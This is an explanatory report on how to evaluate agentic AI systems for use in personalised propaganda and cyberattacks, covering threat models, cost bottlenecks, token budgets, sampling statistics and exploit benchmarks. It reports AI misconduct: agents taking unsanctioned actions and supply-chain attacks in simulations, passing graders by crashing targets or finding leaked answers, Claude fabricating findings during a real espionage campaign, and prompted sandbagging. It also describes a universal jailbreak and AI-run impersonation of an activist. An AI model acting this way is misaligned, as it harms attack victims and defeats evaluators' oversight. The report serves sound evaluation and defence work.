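# Testing AI agents for use in personalised propaganda and cyberattacks, and who should run the tests

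## The question and the parties involved

An agentic AI system pursues a complex goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, with limited direct supervision. Most current systems are built on a large language model, a program that is trained on text and can write prose and computer code. Software around the model, called a scaffold, gives it tools and memory and runs it in a loop. The model generates an instruction, the scaffold carries it out and returns the result, and the model generates the next instruction. Companies use these systems for programming, research and office work. Criminals and state services use them too, and the firms that train the models now publish reports on the cases they catch.

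A misuse evaluation tests how much a system could help a person who intends harm. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper OpenAI published in December 2023, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues suggested that frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, could run misuse evaluations to check whether their models can generate individualised propaganda or assist in cyberattacks. Individualised propaganda means persuasive political or ideological messages tailored to what the sender knows about each recipient.

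The suggestion to test agents for use in personalised propaganda and cyberattacks takes up one paragraph in a section mostly about reliability, meaning whether an agent will do the job its owner wants done. Shavit and colleagues treat harm as a separate problem and say developers and deployers have to find out how much harm a system could enable, whether intended by a user or accidental. They add that it "may be important" to require deployers, or developers acting for them, to run such evaluations, since deployers could use the results to decide what other precautions to take. For guidance, they point to work then under way in the US government (Executive Order 14110) and among other governments (the Bletchley Declaration). They note in a footnote that OpenAI had already committed to testing for these capabilities.

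The authors say they have no strong recommendations yet on how to structure accountability, and they close the section with a list of open questions. One is which misusable capabilities developers and deployers should be "obligated to test for", both in specific sectors and for agents in general. Another is which evaluations people should expect from the developer rather than the deployer. It is hard to decide what to test without also deciding who must test it, because the parties know different things about the system and control different parts of it.

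### Developer, deployer and user

Shavit and colleagues distinguish three main parties. The model developer trains the model that the agent runs on, which broadly determines what the system can do. The system deployer builds and operates the product on top of the model, which includes writing the standing instructions, connecting the tools and providing the interface. The user starts a session and gives the agent its goal.

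The white paper's example is a scheduling assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4. OpenAI is the developer because it trained the model. OpenAI also runs the infrastructure that serves the model and connects it to tools, while an application company designs the interface, chooses the instructions and supplies a template for the emails the assistant sends. Both firms are therefore deployers. The customer who asks for a meeting next week is the user. If the application company fine-tunes the model by training it further on its own data, it may also take on part of the developer's role. The white paper leaves open how firms that share a role should divide its duties.

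The authors use these roles to sort practices and warn against treating them as a rule for assigning blame. With an agent that makes medical diagnoses, for example, a user who is a hospital doctor may bear more responsibility, while the deployer may bear more if the product is an app sold to patients.

The scheduling assistant shows why the division matters for misuse testing. A developer that tests the bare model can learn whether it writes persuasive text, but not whether a particular product can read a contact list and send mail from a real person's account. The deployer knows about the mailbox but may be unable to test the model with its built-in restrictions removed. The division is also less clear when the user is the adversary. A malicious user with programming skills can buy access to a model and write the scaffold himself. He is then both user and deployer, and there is no one between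 him and the developer with an interest in testing.

### Capability, propensity, safeguards and risk

Capability is what a system can do when it is set up to perform as well as possible. Propensity is what it tends to do unprompted or under ordinary instructions. Safeguards are the refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits that restrict how users can use a capability. Real-world risk is the likelihood and severity of actual harm, and it depends on many factors that no model test covers, such as how well the targets defend themselves and what the attacker could have done without AI.

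An evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's model-testing body, shows how much these can differ. The model had an average pass rate of 71.4% on the institute's expert-level cyber tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It also completed a simulated 32-step intrusion into a corporate network in 2 of 10 attempts. These results measure capability, and would have been the same whether OpenAI's safeguards were perfect or absent.

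The institute examined the safeguards separately. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI researchers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting past the model's protections, and that it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated the protections, but AISI could not verify the final version, so the strength of the safeguards that mattered for the public remained unknown. The risk was even less certain. According to The Decoder, the model could clearly attack poorly protected networks, but whether it could succeed against well-defended systems was an open question.

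Propensity needs its own test because an agent may do harm that nobody asked for. In September 2026 AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks on a supplier as a way of reaching its customers) more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. That finding concerns an agent exceeding its instructions. It doesn't measure how well the same agent would carry out an attack for a criminal, and an agent that never exceeds its instructions may still be very capable of doing so.

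One set of runs can provide evidence about several of these quantities, which makes them easy to confuse. OpenAI describes a cyber evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, another of its models, in which AISI switched off the cyber classifiers (filters that detect harmful requests) to measure the model's underlying capability. The agent took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into the simulated network. Because the filters were off, those runs are a poor guide to what an ordinary customer could do. They are still evidence about the agent's conduct, though AISI says this may have been partly because nobody had told the agents explicitly how they could and could not use the open internet.

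OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports a perfect score for Astra on ExploitBench, a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks. It notes that the results shown come from a special-access configuration, not the default product. The score therefore does not measure what a member of the public can do with Astra.

### What an agent adds to a text generator

A text generator can explain a technique or draft code, but a person still has to run the code, interpret any errors and decide what to try next. An intrusion consists largely of this kind of work, since each step depends on the result of the last. An agent can run the code and read the results itself. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) accordingly distinguish two routes to harm in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. In "uplift", the AI system works alongside a person and lowers the skill the attack requires. In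 "autonomy", it is the main operator and carries out the attack from first reconnaissance to final objective.

The second route affects the number of attacks as well as the skill behind them. Shavit and colleagues observed in 2023 that cyber defence relies on human monitoring and response, which works because the number of human attackers limits the number of attacks. If agents take over the attackers' labour faster than the defenders', that limit disappears. They added that agents could instead make monitoring take less labour than attacking, and that the net effect is very hard to predict for any one domain.

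Two real propaganda operations show the difference between using a model to generate text and also letting it decide what accounts do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes a Kenyan case in which one person supplied topics, talking points and hashtags, and had Claude, Anthropic's model, turn them into batches of exactly 50 tweets. Claude was generating text, adding volume and a natural tone to a message the person had already settled. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial operation in which Claude also decided when fake accounts would comment on, like or re-share real users' posts, following political personas that the operators had set up.

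A more capable agent can do more of the work of looking up a recipient, tailoring a message to what it finds, sending it, reading the reply and adjusting the next message. The reply matters most because it lets the agent respond to a particular reader's objection. Leaflet campaigns have been able to tailor their text by district for decades, but they can't respond in this way. Human canvassers can, but an agent lets a small staff hold more such conversations at once.

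More conversations do not necessarily mean more influence. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of accounts, likely of Chinese origin, whose operators used ChatGPT to write comments and create images. The operators of one cluster also asked for code to automate logins and interactions across several platforms. Most of the posts OpenAI traced drew little or no observable engagement. The company placed the activity in Category One of the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far an influence operation spreads. Category One means that the activity stayed on a single platform. An evaluator who tested only the fluency of the comments would have learned very little about the danger.

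OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that a meaningful share of threat activity involves requests, such as translating a text or modifying code, that are innocent or abusive depending on context. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) adds that threat actors typically combine AI with conventional tools, such as websites and social media accounts. Both observations are reasons not to judge a system one prompt at a time.

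### A cyber espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

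The attackers built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The framework split the campaign into small technical tasks and assigned them to several instances of the model. The AI system surveyed the targets' networks, looked for weaknesses, exploited them, collected credentials, moved through internal systems and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. It also kept records so that the work could resume days later. The tools were mostly open-source security software, so the attackers' own contribution was to combine existing parts.

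Human operators chose the targets and falsely told the model that the work was defensive security testing. Each task looked legitimate on its own. After that, the operators stepped in mainly when the attack escalated, approving the move from reconnaissance to active exploitation, the use of stolen credentials and the final selection of data to take. In one sequence Anthropic describes, the model worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

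Anthropic estimates that its AI system, Claude, did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The company inferred this from the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. It gives no formula, so the figure is best read as an informed judgement by the one party that could see the logs. The figure also measures only the amount of work, and the remaining 10 to 20% included most of the decisions that determined the outcome. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes fabricated them, reporting credentials that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery, so the attackers had to check its claims. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

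By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that the same operating model had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals. People still selected targets and reviewed results. The company also warned that more autonomous attacks are not necessarily more severe, because a person had directed every step in several of the most serious compromises.

### An influence operation

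The same Anthropic report describes an operation, GTG-84006, aimed at Iranians at home and abroad. Anthropic linked it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition movement, and to its political front, the National Council of Resistance of Iran. At least four of the people running it worked for the council's official media outlets.

The operators used a shared agent platform built on Claude, with long-term memory files in each workspace. They cloned the Telegram account of a real activist and had the agent read roughly 8,400 of his posts to copy his style. The agent then held live political conversations with his contacts, who, to Anthropic's knowledge, did not know AI was involved. The operators also collected material from more than 500 social media channels and built profiles of people inside Iran, grouped by city, age, occupation, political alignment and arrest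 history. Anthropic infers that the operation grouped people this way to tailor messages to each audience. The operation also used about 52,000 archived messages to compile psychological dossiers on dozens of individuals.

Human involvement was more bureaucratic than in the espionage case. People picked the cause and the person to impersonate, loaded the movement's doctrine into the agent's memory and wrote its standing instructions, including lists of approved sources and banned words. A committee approved output, and content correctors passed drafts to managers. The agent could keep producing material within those rules without a person directing each session.

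Anthropic placed the operation in Category Two of the Breakout Scale, meaning that it spread over several platforms without reaching a wider public. Anthropic could not confirm how much genuine engagement the operation's amplification accounts drew. A model developer can see an operation being built but not what happens after the messages are sent. The case is therefore good evidence that an agent can profile people and converse with them under a false identity, but Anthropic's records cannot show whether any of the activist's contacts changed their minds.

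## Choosing the threats and setting up the system under test

### From a threat model to a test

A threat model specifies an actor, a target, a goal and the sequence of steps that would lead to harm. For example, a small criminal gang breaks into a regional hospital's network, encrypts its records and demands a ransom. An evaluator can list the steps in this scenario and ask whether an agent makes each one easier, which isn't possible with a claim as vague as "AI could help hackers".

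The meaning of a test result depends on which attacker the testers choose to consider. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) sorts attackers on a five-level scale that runs from amateurs to the top-priority operations of cyber-capable institutions. An agent that can write working malicious software saves some time for an intelligence service with its own programmers, but it gives an amateur an ability he didn't have.

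Murray and colleagues modelled nine cyberattack scenarios and described each by four quantities. In simplified form, their product is the harm to expect in a year:

expected annual harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success

Suppose AI raised the number of actors, the number of attempts per actor and the probability of success by 50% each, and left the damage per success unchanged. Expected harm would be about 3.4 times as large (1.5³), though each increase alone looks modest. Testing whether an attack succeeds helps estimate only the change in the probability of success.

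To link test scores to the terms in the equation, the researchers asked nine cybersecurity experts how each term would change if an AI system reached a given score on public benchmarks. The experts did this for one scenario, and language models playing experts supplied estimates at larger scale. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, which seems right. The equation is still useful for planning, because an evaluator can use it to see which term a proposed test would inform and which terms he would still have to guess.

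### Finding the step that costs attackers most

An AI agent gives an attacker little help if it only speeds up a step that was already easy. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind based their test method on this point in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven representative types of attack, including phishing, malicious software and attacks through previously unknown flaws. They looked for the bottlenecks in each type, selected tests aimed at those steps, and used the results to judge how far a model could reduce the resources an attacker needs.

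To find the bottlenecks, the researchers combined incident records with a survey. Ten offensive-security experts at Google estimated the working days and money needed for each phase of repeating 13 major attacks from 2010 onwards. The hypothetical attacker had the skill of a median Google security expert and no AI tools. The researchers converted days into dollars using a salary of $500,000 and called a phase a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost.

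| Phase | What the attacker does | Cases in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | 7 | 19.2% |
| Weaponization | Prepares the malicious tool | 9 | 35.9% |
| Delivery | Gets the tool to the target | 4 | 8.3% |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to gain entry | 4 | 9.8% |
| Installation | Secures lasting access | 2 | 3.2% |
| Command and control | Directs the compromised machines | 3 | 6.4% |
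| Actions on objectives | Steals, spies or destroys | 5 | 17.6% |

The averages seem to cover all 13 attacks, because several are below the 10% threshold and the column adds up to about 100%. Rodriguez and colleagues, however, describe them as covering only the cases in which a phase was a bottleneck.

In an attack with these average shares, an agent that halved the cost of weaponization would make the whole attack about 18% cheaper, while one that eliminated the cost of installation would save 3%. Bottlenecks also change as costs fall. If weaponization became free, reconnaissance would go from 19% of the original cost to about 30% of what remained. An evaluator therefore has to repeat the analysis as models improve.

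The shares depend on the assumed attacker. A step that takes a Google expert several weeks may be impossible for an amateur, which makes it his bottleneck whatever its share in the table. The sample is also small enough for one case to change the shares substantially. Without SolarWinds, the 2020 compromise of a software supplier, the share for actions on objectives drops from 17.6% to 11%.

Rodriguez and colleagues propose several ways to measure the effort and expense of an attack when an agent is used. An evaluator can compare the agent's time with that of a person or a non-AI tool, record its success rate, estimate how much expertise the user still needs, and check whether the agent can repeat the task across many targets. They ran 50 unpublished capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver has to get past some piece of security to find a hidden string. Gemini 2.0 Flash,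 a Google model of the time, solved 11. Its success rate was 40% on challenges about avoiding detection and attribution, and about 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. Converting such rates into days or dollars saved still took judgement, so the method is better for choosing what to test than for estimating those savings.

The type of test should also fit how the attacker would use the system. Liu and colleagues test for uplift with capture-the-flag challenges, and for autonomy with complete attack sequences in more realistic environments. Their challenges measure uplift only indirectly, because the agent works alone. Measuring it directly requires having people attempt the task with and without the agent.

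### The same reasoning for propaganda

A small political organisation that wanted to turn undecided voters in one region against a referendum proposal would have to find out about the voters, write messages that suit them, obtain accounts that the platforms won't remove, reach the voters and answer those who reply. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a general procedure that an evaluator can apply to this case. It includes estimating the baseline risk with little or no AI use, and then estimating how AI would change each quantity in that estimate.

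Writing, the obvious thing to test, may no longer be the step that takes the most work. Reaching an audience seems to have been harder for the Chinese-origin operation that OpenAI described. An evaluator who found the same for their chosen actor would give the agent realistic fictional profiles and accounts, and measure how many staff hours it saves in researching recipients, placing messages and keeping up conversations.

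The damage term is harder to estimate for propaganda than for cybercrime, where Murray and colleagues measure damage in money. A propaganda evaluator has to choose another outcome, such as a change in opinion or in the intention to vote, and needs human participants to measure it. This takes many more participants than the ten or so runs common in agent tests.

### Bare model, scaffold or finished product

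Testing the bare model, with no tools, takes few resources and makes it easy to compare models. However, it reveals little about what an attacker could do, because an attacker will connect the model to tools immediately. Testing a model inside a scaffold comes closer to what a capable attacker would build, and is the sensible default for measuring capability. Testing the finished product is the right choice for finding out what its customers could do with it, because the product includes the deployer's instructions, connected accounts and filters.

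The scaffold can matter more than the choice of model. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full capability. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites work by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, showing that differences in elicitation changed results on certain agentic tasks much more than differences between model versions did. The paper also illustrates how small shortfalls compound. If nine aspects of a set-up each retain 90% of what the model could do, and the losses are independent, only 39% remains (0.9⁹). Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that real losses overlap and can compensate for each other, so this figure is not a basis for correcting scores.

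Rodriguez and colleagues ran their tests in two scaffolds, their own and the one supplied by the firm that wrote the challenges. This precaution takes little effort. If the results differ greatly, the evaluator learns that the score depends on the software around the model.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's policy of basing its elicitation effort on the resources of the actors in the threat model. The techniques listed include fine-tuning, multi-agent set-ups and whichever tools improve performance most. The reviewers gave the policy 75% on this criterion. They wanted it to state what resources the developer assumes attackers have, and how much computing power goes into fine-tuning. Without those figures, outsiders can't check whether the testers tried as hard as an attacker would.

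### Safeguards on or off

When a model is tested with its safeguards on, it may fail a task because it can't do it or because it refuses. *RangeFactory* (2026), a benchmark of simulated intrusions, counts refusals as failures, along with early stopping and exhausted budgets. This is a reasonable way to measure what a particular system will do when given the task, but treating the score as a measure of capability would underrate a model that refuses often.

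To measure capability, an evaluator should turn off as many safeguards as the developer will allow. AISI's *Incident Report* describes testing for misuse under deliberately permissive conditions, with some safety filters disabled and access to the open internet. These conditions approximate those of an attacker who has got past the filters. They also fit open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run without the filters.

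The evaluator should report runs with the safeguards on separately from runs with them off. The evaluator should also record how many failures were refusals, which takes almost no effort and lets a reader recalculate the score.

### Tools, budgets and the floor on capability

A genuine success shows that a model can do a task, but a model that fails might still succeed with different tools, instructions or limits. A test result is therefore a lower bound on capability, and another evaluator or an attacker might get more out of the same model.

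Evaluators have studied the computing budget more closely than any other limit. They usually measure it in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and generates. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports joint work with Irregular, a security-testing company, in which each organisation gave models far larger budgets than usual on its private cyber tasks. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or steps in the agent's loop. A year earlier, when models gained less from long runs, Rodriguez and colleagues had allowed 30 commands per challenge, a cap that would now cut off much of what a new model can do.

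McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, extended the work to seven benchmarks in several fields. They raised the token limits, let models summarise earlier work when their memory filled up, and let them answer more than once. On a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average. On a medical benchmark, a much larger increase in tokens added almost nothing. On AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at the 50-million-token limit. They used one simple scaffold throughout and describe the performance they elicited as a lower bound.

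Token budgets also affect how fast models appear to improve. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of cyber task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the most capable models, the estimate rose from about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Across the past year's models, the trend was roughly 60% steeper at the larger budget. The 14-hour estimate may extend beyond any task the models attempted, because an earlier AISI post gave 12 hours as the length of the longest task in its suite. Tasks that are too easy also give only a lower bound on ability, because a model that solves everything in the suite might have solved harder tasks too.

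The benefit of a larger token budget depends on how it is used and whether the agent gets feedback. An evaluator can give an agent one long run or divide the same budget among several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues found that short parallel runs helped least on tasks in which the agent changes a persistent environment, and an intrusion is such a task. They also found that, on a test of expert academic knowledge, repeated answers raised scores by 25 percentage points when models learned whether each answer was correct and by 9 when they didn't. An intruder can often see whether he has gained access, but a propagandist rarely knows whether a message changed anyone's mind. AISI suspects that larger budgets help less where feedback is absent, delayed or noisy. If so, token limits would be a smaller problem in propaganda tests than in cyber tests.

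The right budget depends on the actor. According to McFadyen and colleagues, results at large budgets indicate what well-resourced actors could do, and results at small ones what poorer actors could do. Evaluators should therefore publish the score at each level of spending. They can decide when to stop raising the budget by using Irregular's measure of cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It tends to be high at small budgets because few runs succeed, then falls, and rises again once most of the extra tokens go into runs that have already gone wrong.

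AISI's runs cost about $10 on average at the 50-million-token limit, and always less than $60. At $10 a run, testing a model five times on each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550. If a model succeeded in 30% of runs, its user would pay about $33 per success, which even an amateur could afford.

### What to compare the system with

Uplift is how much an agent helps a person beyond the other tools they have, so measuring it requires a comparison, most obviously with people working without AI. In an uplift study, the evaluator gives one group of participants the agent and another group only a search engine and ordinary software, then compares their speed and success. This measures uplift directly, but it takes time and many participants, who may be unlike the attackers in the threat model.

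Comparing the new model with an older one is quicker and suits a release decision, because an attacker who already has a capable public model gains only the difference between the two. But if each model is only slightly more useful than the last, an evaluator who makes only this comparison can miss a large cumulative gain. Murray and colleagues avoid this by keeping a fixed baseline with little or no AI use. An evaluator can also report both comparisons.

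Testers comparing two models should give both the same budget, large enough for the better one to show its advantage. They also should not assume that a new model can do everything its predecessor could. AISI found that newer models did better than older ones on average but worse on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

### Repeated attempts and small samples

An attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1−(1−*p*)^*k*. With *p* = 0.3 and five tries, that is 1−0.7⁵, or 83%. Even with *p* = 0.01, a hundred tries give a 63% chance, and at $10 a try they would cost $1,000.

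The assumption of independence often fails. If an agent succeeds 60% of the time against half of all networks and never against the other half, its average success rate is 30%. But its chance of at least one success in five tries at a randomly chosen network is only about 49%, because more tries don't help against the networks it can't breach. The formula applies to repeated tries at one target, so evaluators shouldn't use an average over many targets in it. *RangeFactory* ran each model once on each range under each condition, which gives a broad average over 1,148 simulated networks but can't separate tasks that a model sometimes solves from tasks it never solves. On a real network, failed tries may also alert the defenders and make later tries harder.

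The number of successful runs a test should require to rule out luck depends on the test's purpose. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach only if the model solves it in at least two of five runs. A task that a model solves 30% of the time would meet this threshold slightly less than half the time. The rule is sensible for tracking progress between models, but too strict for a threat where one success is enough to cause the harm.

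Small samples leave wide uncertainty. An exact 95% interval contains every success rate that the observed result doesn't rule out at that level of confidence:

| Successes | Runs | True success rates compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0% to about 31% |
| 3 | 10 | about 7% to 65% |
| 6 | 10 | about 26% to 88% |
| 12 | 12 | about 74% to 100% |

Ten failures in a row are weak evidence of safety. An evaluator would need 72 runs without a success to bring the upper limit on the success rate below 5%.

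Comparisons between models have the same problem. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed an AISI intrusion simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 37% of the time. This result alone can't rank the models, so more attempts are needed. An earlier published count for GPT-5.5 on AISI's 32-step simulation was 2 of 10, and chance could easily explain the difference between that and 3 of 10.

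### Errors that more runs do not remove

These intervals cover only chance variation between runs under the same conditions. If the environment is flawed, extra runs produce a narrower interval around the wrong number. AISI resamples tasks as well as runs when it calculates uncertainty, so its intervals also reflect which tasks happened to be in the suite. They still don't account for kinds of task that the suite lacks, or for the difference between a test network and a well-defended real one.

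An agent can also succeed without doing what the evaluator meant to test. Hamin and Edelman, writing in 2025 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's model-testing body, describe two ways this happens. In solution contamination, the model has access to information that gives away the answer, for example when an agent with internet access finds a published walkthrough. In grader gaming, the model passes the automatic scoring without completing the intended task. In CAISI's logs, agents succeeded through contamination in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a public set of security challenges. On an internal benchmark about known software flaws, agents passed at least 4.8% of runs by crashing the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw.

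These shares are small, but they are lower bounds. They matter most on hard tasks, where an evaluator may see only one or two successes. A score that includes false successes may also be higher than the model's real capability, so it is not necessarily a floor. *CVE-Bench v2.0*, by ddkang, reports that agents' success rates fell after two flaws of this kind were fixed in CVE-Bench, a separate benchmark.

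Unpublished tasks, such as the 50 that Rodriguez and colleagues used, reduce the chance that answers were in the training data. Cutting off the internet stops an agent from looking answers up, but also removes a tool that a real attacker would have. Clear rules and careful scoring prevent some other shortcuts. NIST, the standards agency to which CAISI belongs, notes that an agent that can run code has many ways to reach a solution nobody intended, so evaluators also have to read what the agent did. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a system in which language models check each transcript against a list of known problems, because there were too many transcripts for people to read. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined for prohibited shortcuts attempted some, and that staff review transcripts by hand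 before the institute publishes capability results.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. It could then treat the task as an exercise and attempt things it would refuse in a real setting, or it could deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI found that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted to, but had no evidence at the time that they did so spontaneously. The error could therefore go in either direction, and a larger sample won't show which. Realistic environments make the model less likely to recognise the test. An evaluator can also compare the score with the model's performance on harmless tasks of similar difficulty. A large unexplained gap would be a reason to recheck the elicitation before concluding from a low score that the model lacks the capability.

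## Testing for cyberattack capability

Tests of cyberattack capability differ mainly in how much of an attack the agent must carry out on its own. Narrow tests are cheap and easy to repeat. Broader tests are closer to a real intrusion, but each can take months to build, and evaluators may run it only ten or twelve times per model.

| Test | Starting conditions | Success | What the score leaves out |
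|---|---|---|---|
| Security puzzle | A small, self-contained system with a weakness in it | The agent finds a hidden string | Choosing targets, linking steps together, avoiding detection |
| Exploit-development benchmark | A known flaw in real software | The agent writes code that demonstrably exploits the flaw | Finding the flaw, reaching a victim's machine, acting once inside |
| Cyber range | A position in or next to a simulated network, and an objective | The agent reaches the objective or completes some of the steps towards it | Whatever the simulation lacks, such as security staff and ordinary users |
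| Human-uplift trial | People with the agent and people without it, all attempting the same task | The group with the agent succeeds more often or works faster | Criminals' motives, patience and accomplices |

### Security puzzles

AISI calls its puzzles narrow tasks and sorts them into four levels of difficulty. Each task tests a specific skill, such as reverse engineering (working out what a program does without seeing its source code). The agent has no network to explore, and no one is trying to stop it.

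On the hardest level, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4%, slightly above the 68.6% that Digital Today gives for Claude Mythos Preview. However, Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* gives Mythos Preview 73% on expert-level puzzles. The two figures for Mythos Preview differ by more than the two models' scores do in Digital Today's comparison, so these scores can't show which model is better.

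Puzzle results can show whether repeated attempts would help an attacker. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for the model, reports scores on SRE-Bench, a set of reverse-engineering tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If every attempt at every task had the same independent chance of success, Sol would have solved about 96% within four (1−0.441⁴), so it evidently kept failing many of the same tasks. Astra solved 88.0% in one attempt and 99.2% within four, so extra attempts let it solve nearly all the tasks it had first missed.

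### AISI's cyber time horizon

AISI also uses its puzzles to estimate a model's cyber time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes with a given reliability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains how staff assign each task a human completion time. They timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. They then run each model with a simple scaffold and 2.5 million tokens per task, and estimate the task length at which it would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, the estimate was 16 minutes.

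The 16 minutes is an expert's working time, not the model's, and the model can't necessarily do everything an expert does in that time. GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes 22 seconds to solve one reverse-engineering task that, according to Digital Today, might take a human expert about 12 hours. AISI notes that models also struggle with some tasks that people do quickly.

AISI measures the pace of progress by fitting an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models over time. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. A separate study by the research firm Lyptus, which tested ten professional security experts, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities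 are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The two estimates use different tasks and reliability levels, so their rough agreement is decent evidence that the horizon was doubling in months rather than years.

The method stops working when models solve the longest tasks, because an evaluator needs failures to see where reliability begins to drop. A common way to describe the drop is an S-shaped curve:

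P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here P(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is then h × 0.25^(1/b). If b = 1 and h = 48 hours, the 80% horizon is 12 hours, and the model would solve six separate 12-hour tasks in a row about 26% of the time. If h is 480 hours instead, the 80% horizon is 120 hours, and the model would solve all six 12-hour tasks about 86% of the time. Six successes are therefore compatible with both horizons, although one is ten times the other.

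AISI ran into this problem in the spring of 2026. Its suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest was 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time within the 2.5-million-token limit. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the limit. Repeating these tasks would make AISI more certain of the success rate on them, but wouldn't show how the models would do on a task lasting a week.

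The token limit makes models fail some tasks, and AISI says that without it success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. The limit also makes models comparable over time, though the results understate what they can do with more tokens. When a model's horizon is close to the length of the suite's longest tasks, it is better read as a minimum than as an exact figure. Evaluators can measure such models precisely again only by adding longer tasks, which are the hardest to time because each human baseline takes an expert a day or more.

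### Exploit-development benchmarks

In ExploitBench and ExploitGym, the model has to turn a known vulnerability in real software into a working exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of it. This is closer to an attacker's work than solving a purpose-built puzzle, but the model does not have to find the vulnerability itself.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench and ExploitGym without production safeguards. On ExploitBench, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. On ExploitGym, they scored 42.4% and 30.3%. OpenAI lifted ExploitGym's six-hour time limit for its own two models, but says this had little impact.

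A perfect score means that ExploitBench can no longer measure improvement, since a better model would also score 100%. The score might also partly reflect memory, since flaws that have been public for years may appear in the training data along with explanations of how to exploit them.

OpenAI built a newer version to address this concern. It uses 20 high-severity vulnerabilities from June to August 2026, all in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. OpenAI reports scores of 39.0% for Astra and 5.5% for Sol on this version.

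Memory may not explain the whole drop from 100% to 39.0%. The recent flaws could be harder to exploit, and OpenAI warns that some may not allow the required result under the test's conditions, so even a perfect attacker might score less than 100%. Twenty flaws are also a small sample. If a model exploited 8 of 20 in one attempt each, the exact 95% confidence interval would run from about 19% to 64%.

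The newer version separates the two models better. Astra's score was about 1.3 times Sol's on the original benchmark and seven times Sol's on the recent flaws. Part of that lead arose because a limit of 300 turns per attempt cut Sol off. At similar settings with fewer limits, Sol reached 11.5%, still less than a third of Astra's score. An evaluator using only the original benchmark would have badly underestimated the gain from one model to the next.

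A benchmark of recent vulnerabilities needs continual upkeep, because the evaluator needs a new set once a later model has trained on text about them. Astra also exploited two previously unknown vulnerabilities during the evaluation, an ability the benchmark was not designed to measure. OpenAI is disclosing the vulnerabilities to the software's maintainers.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

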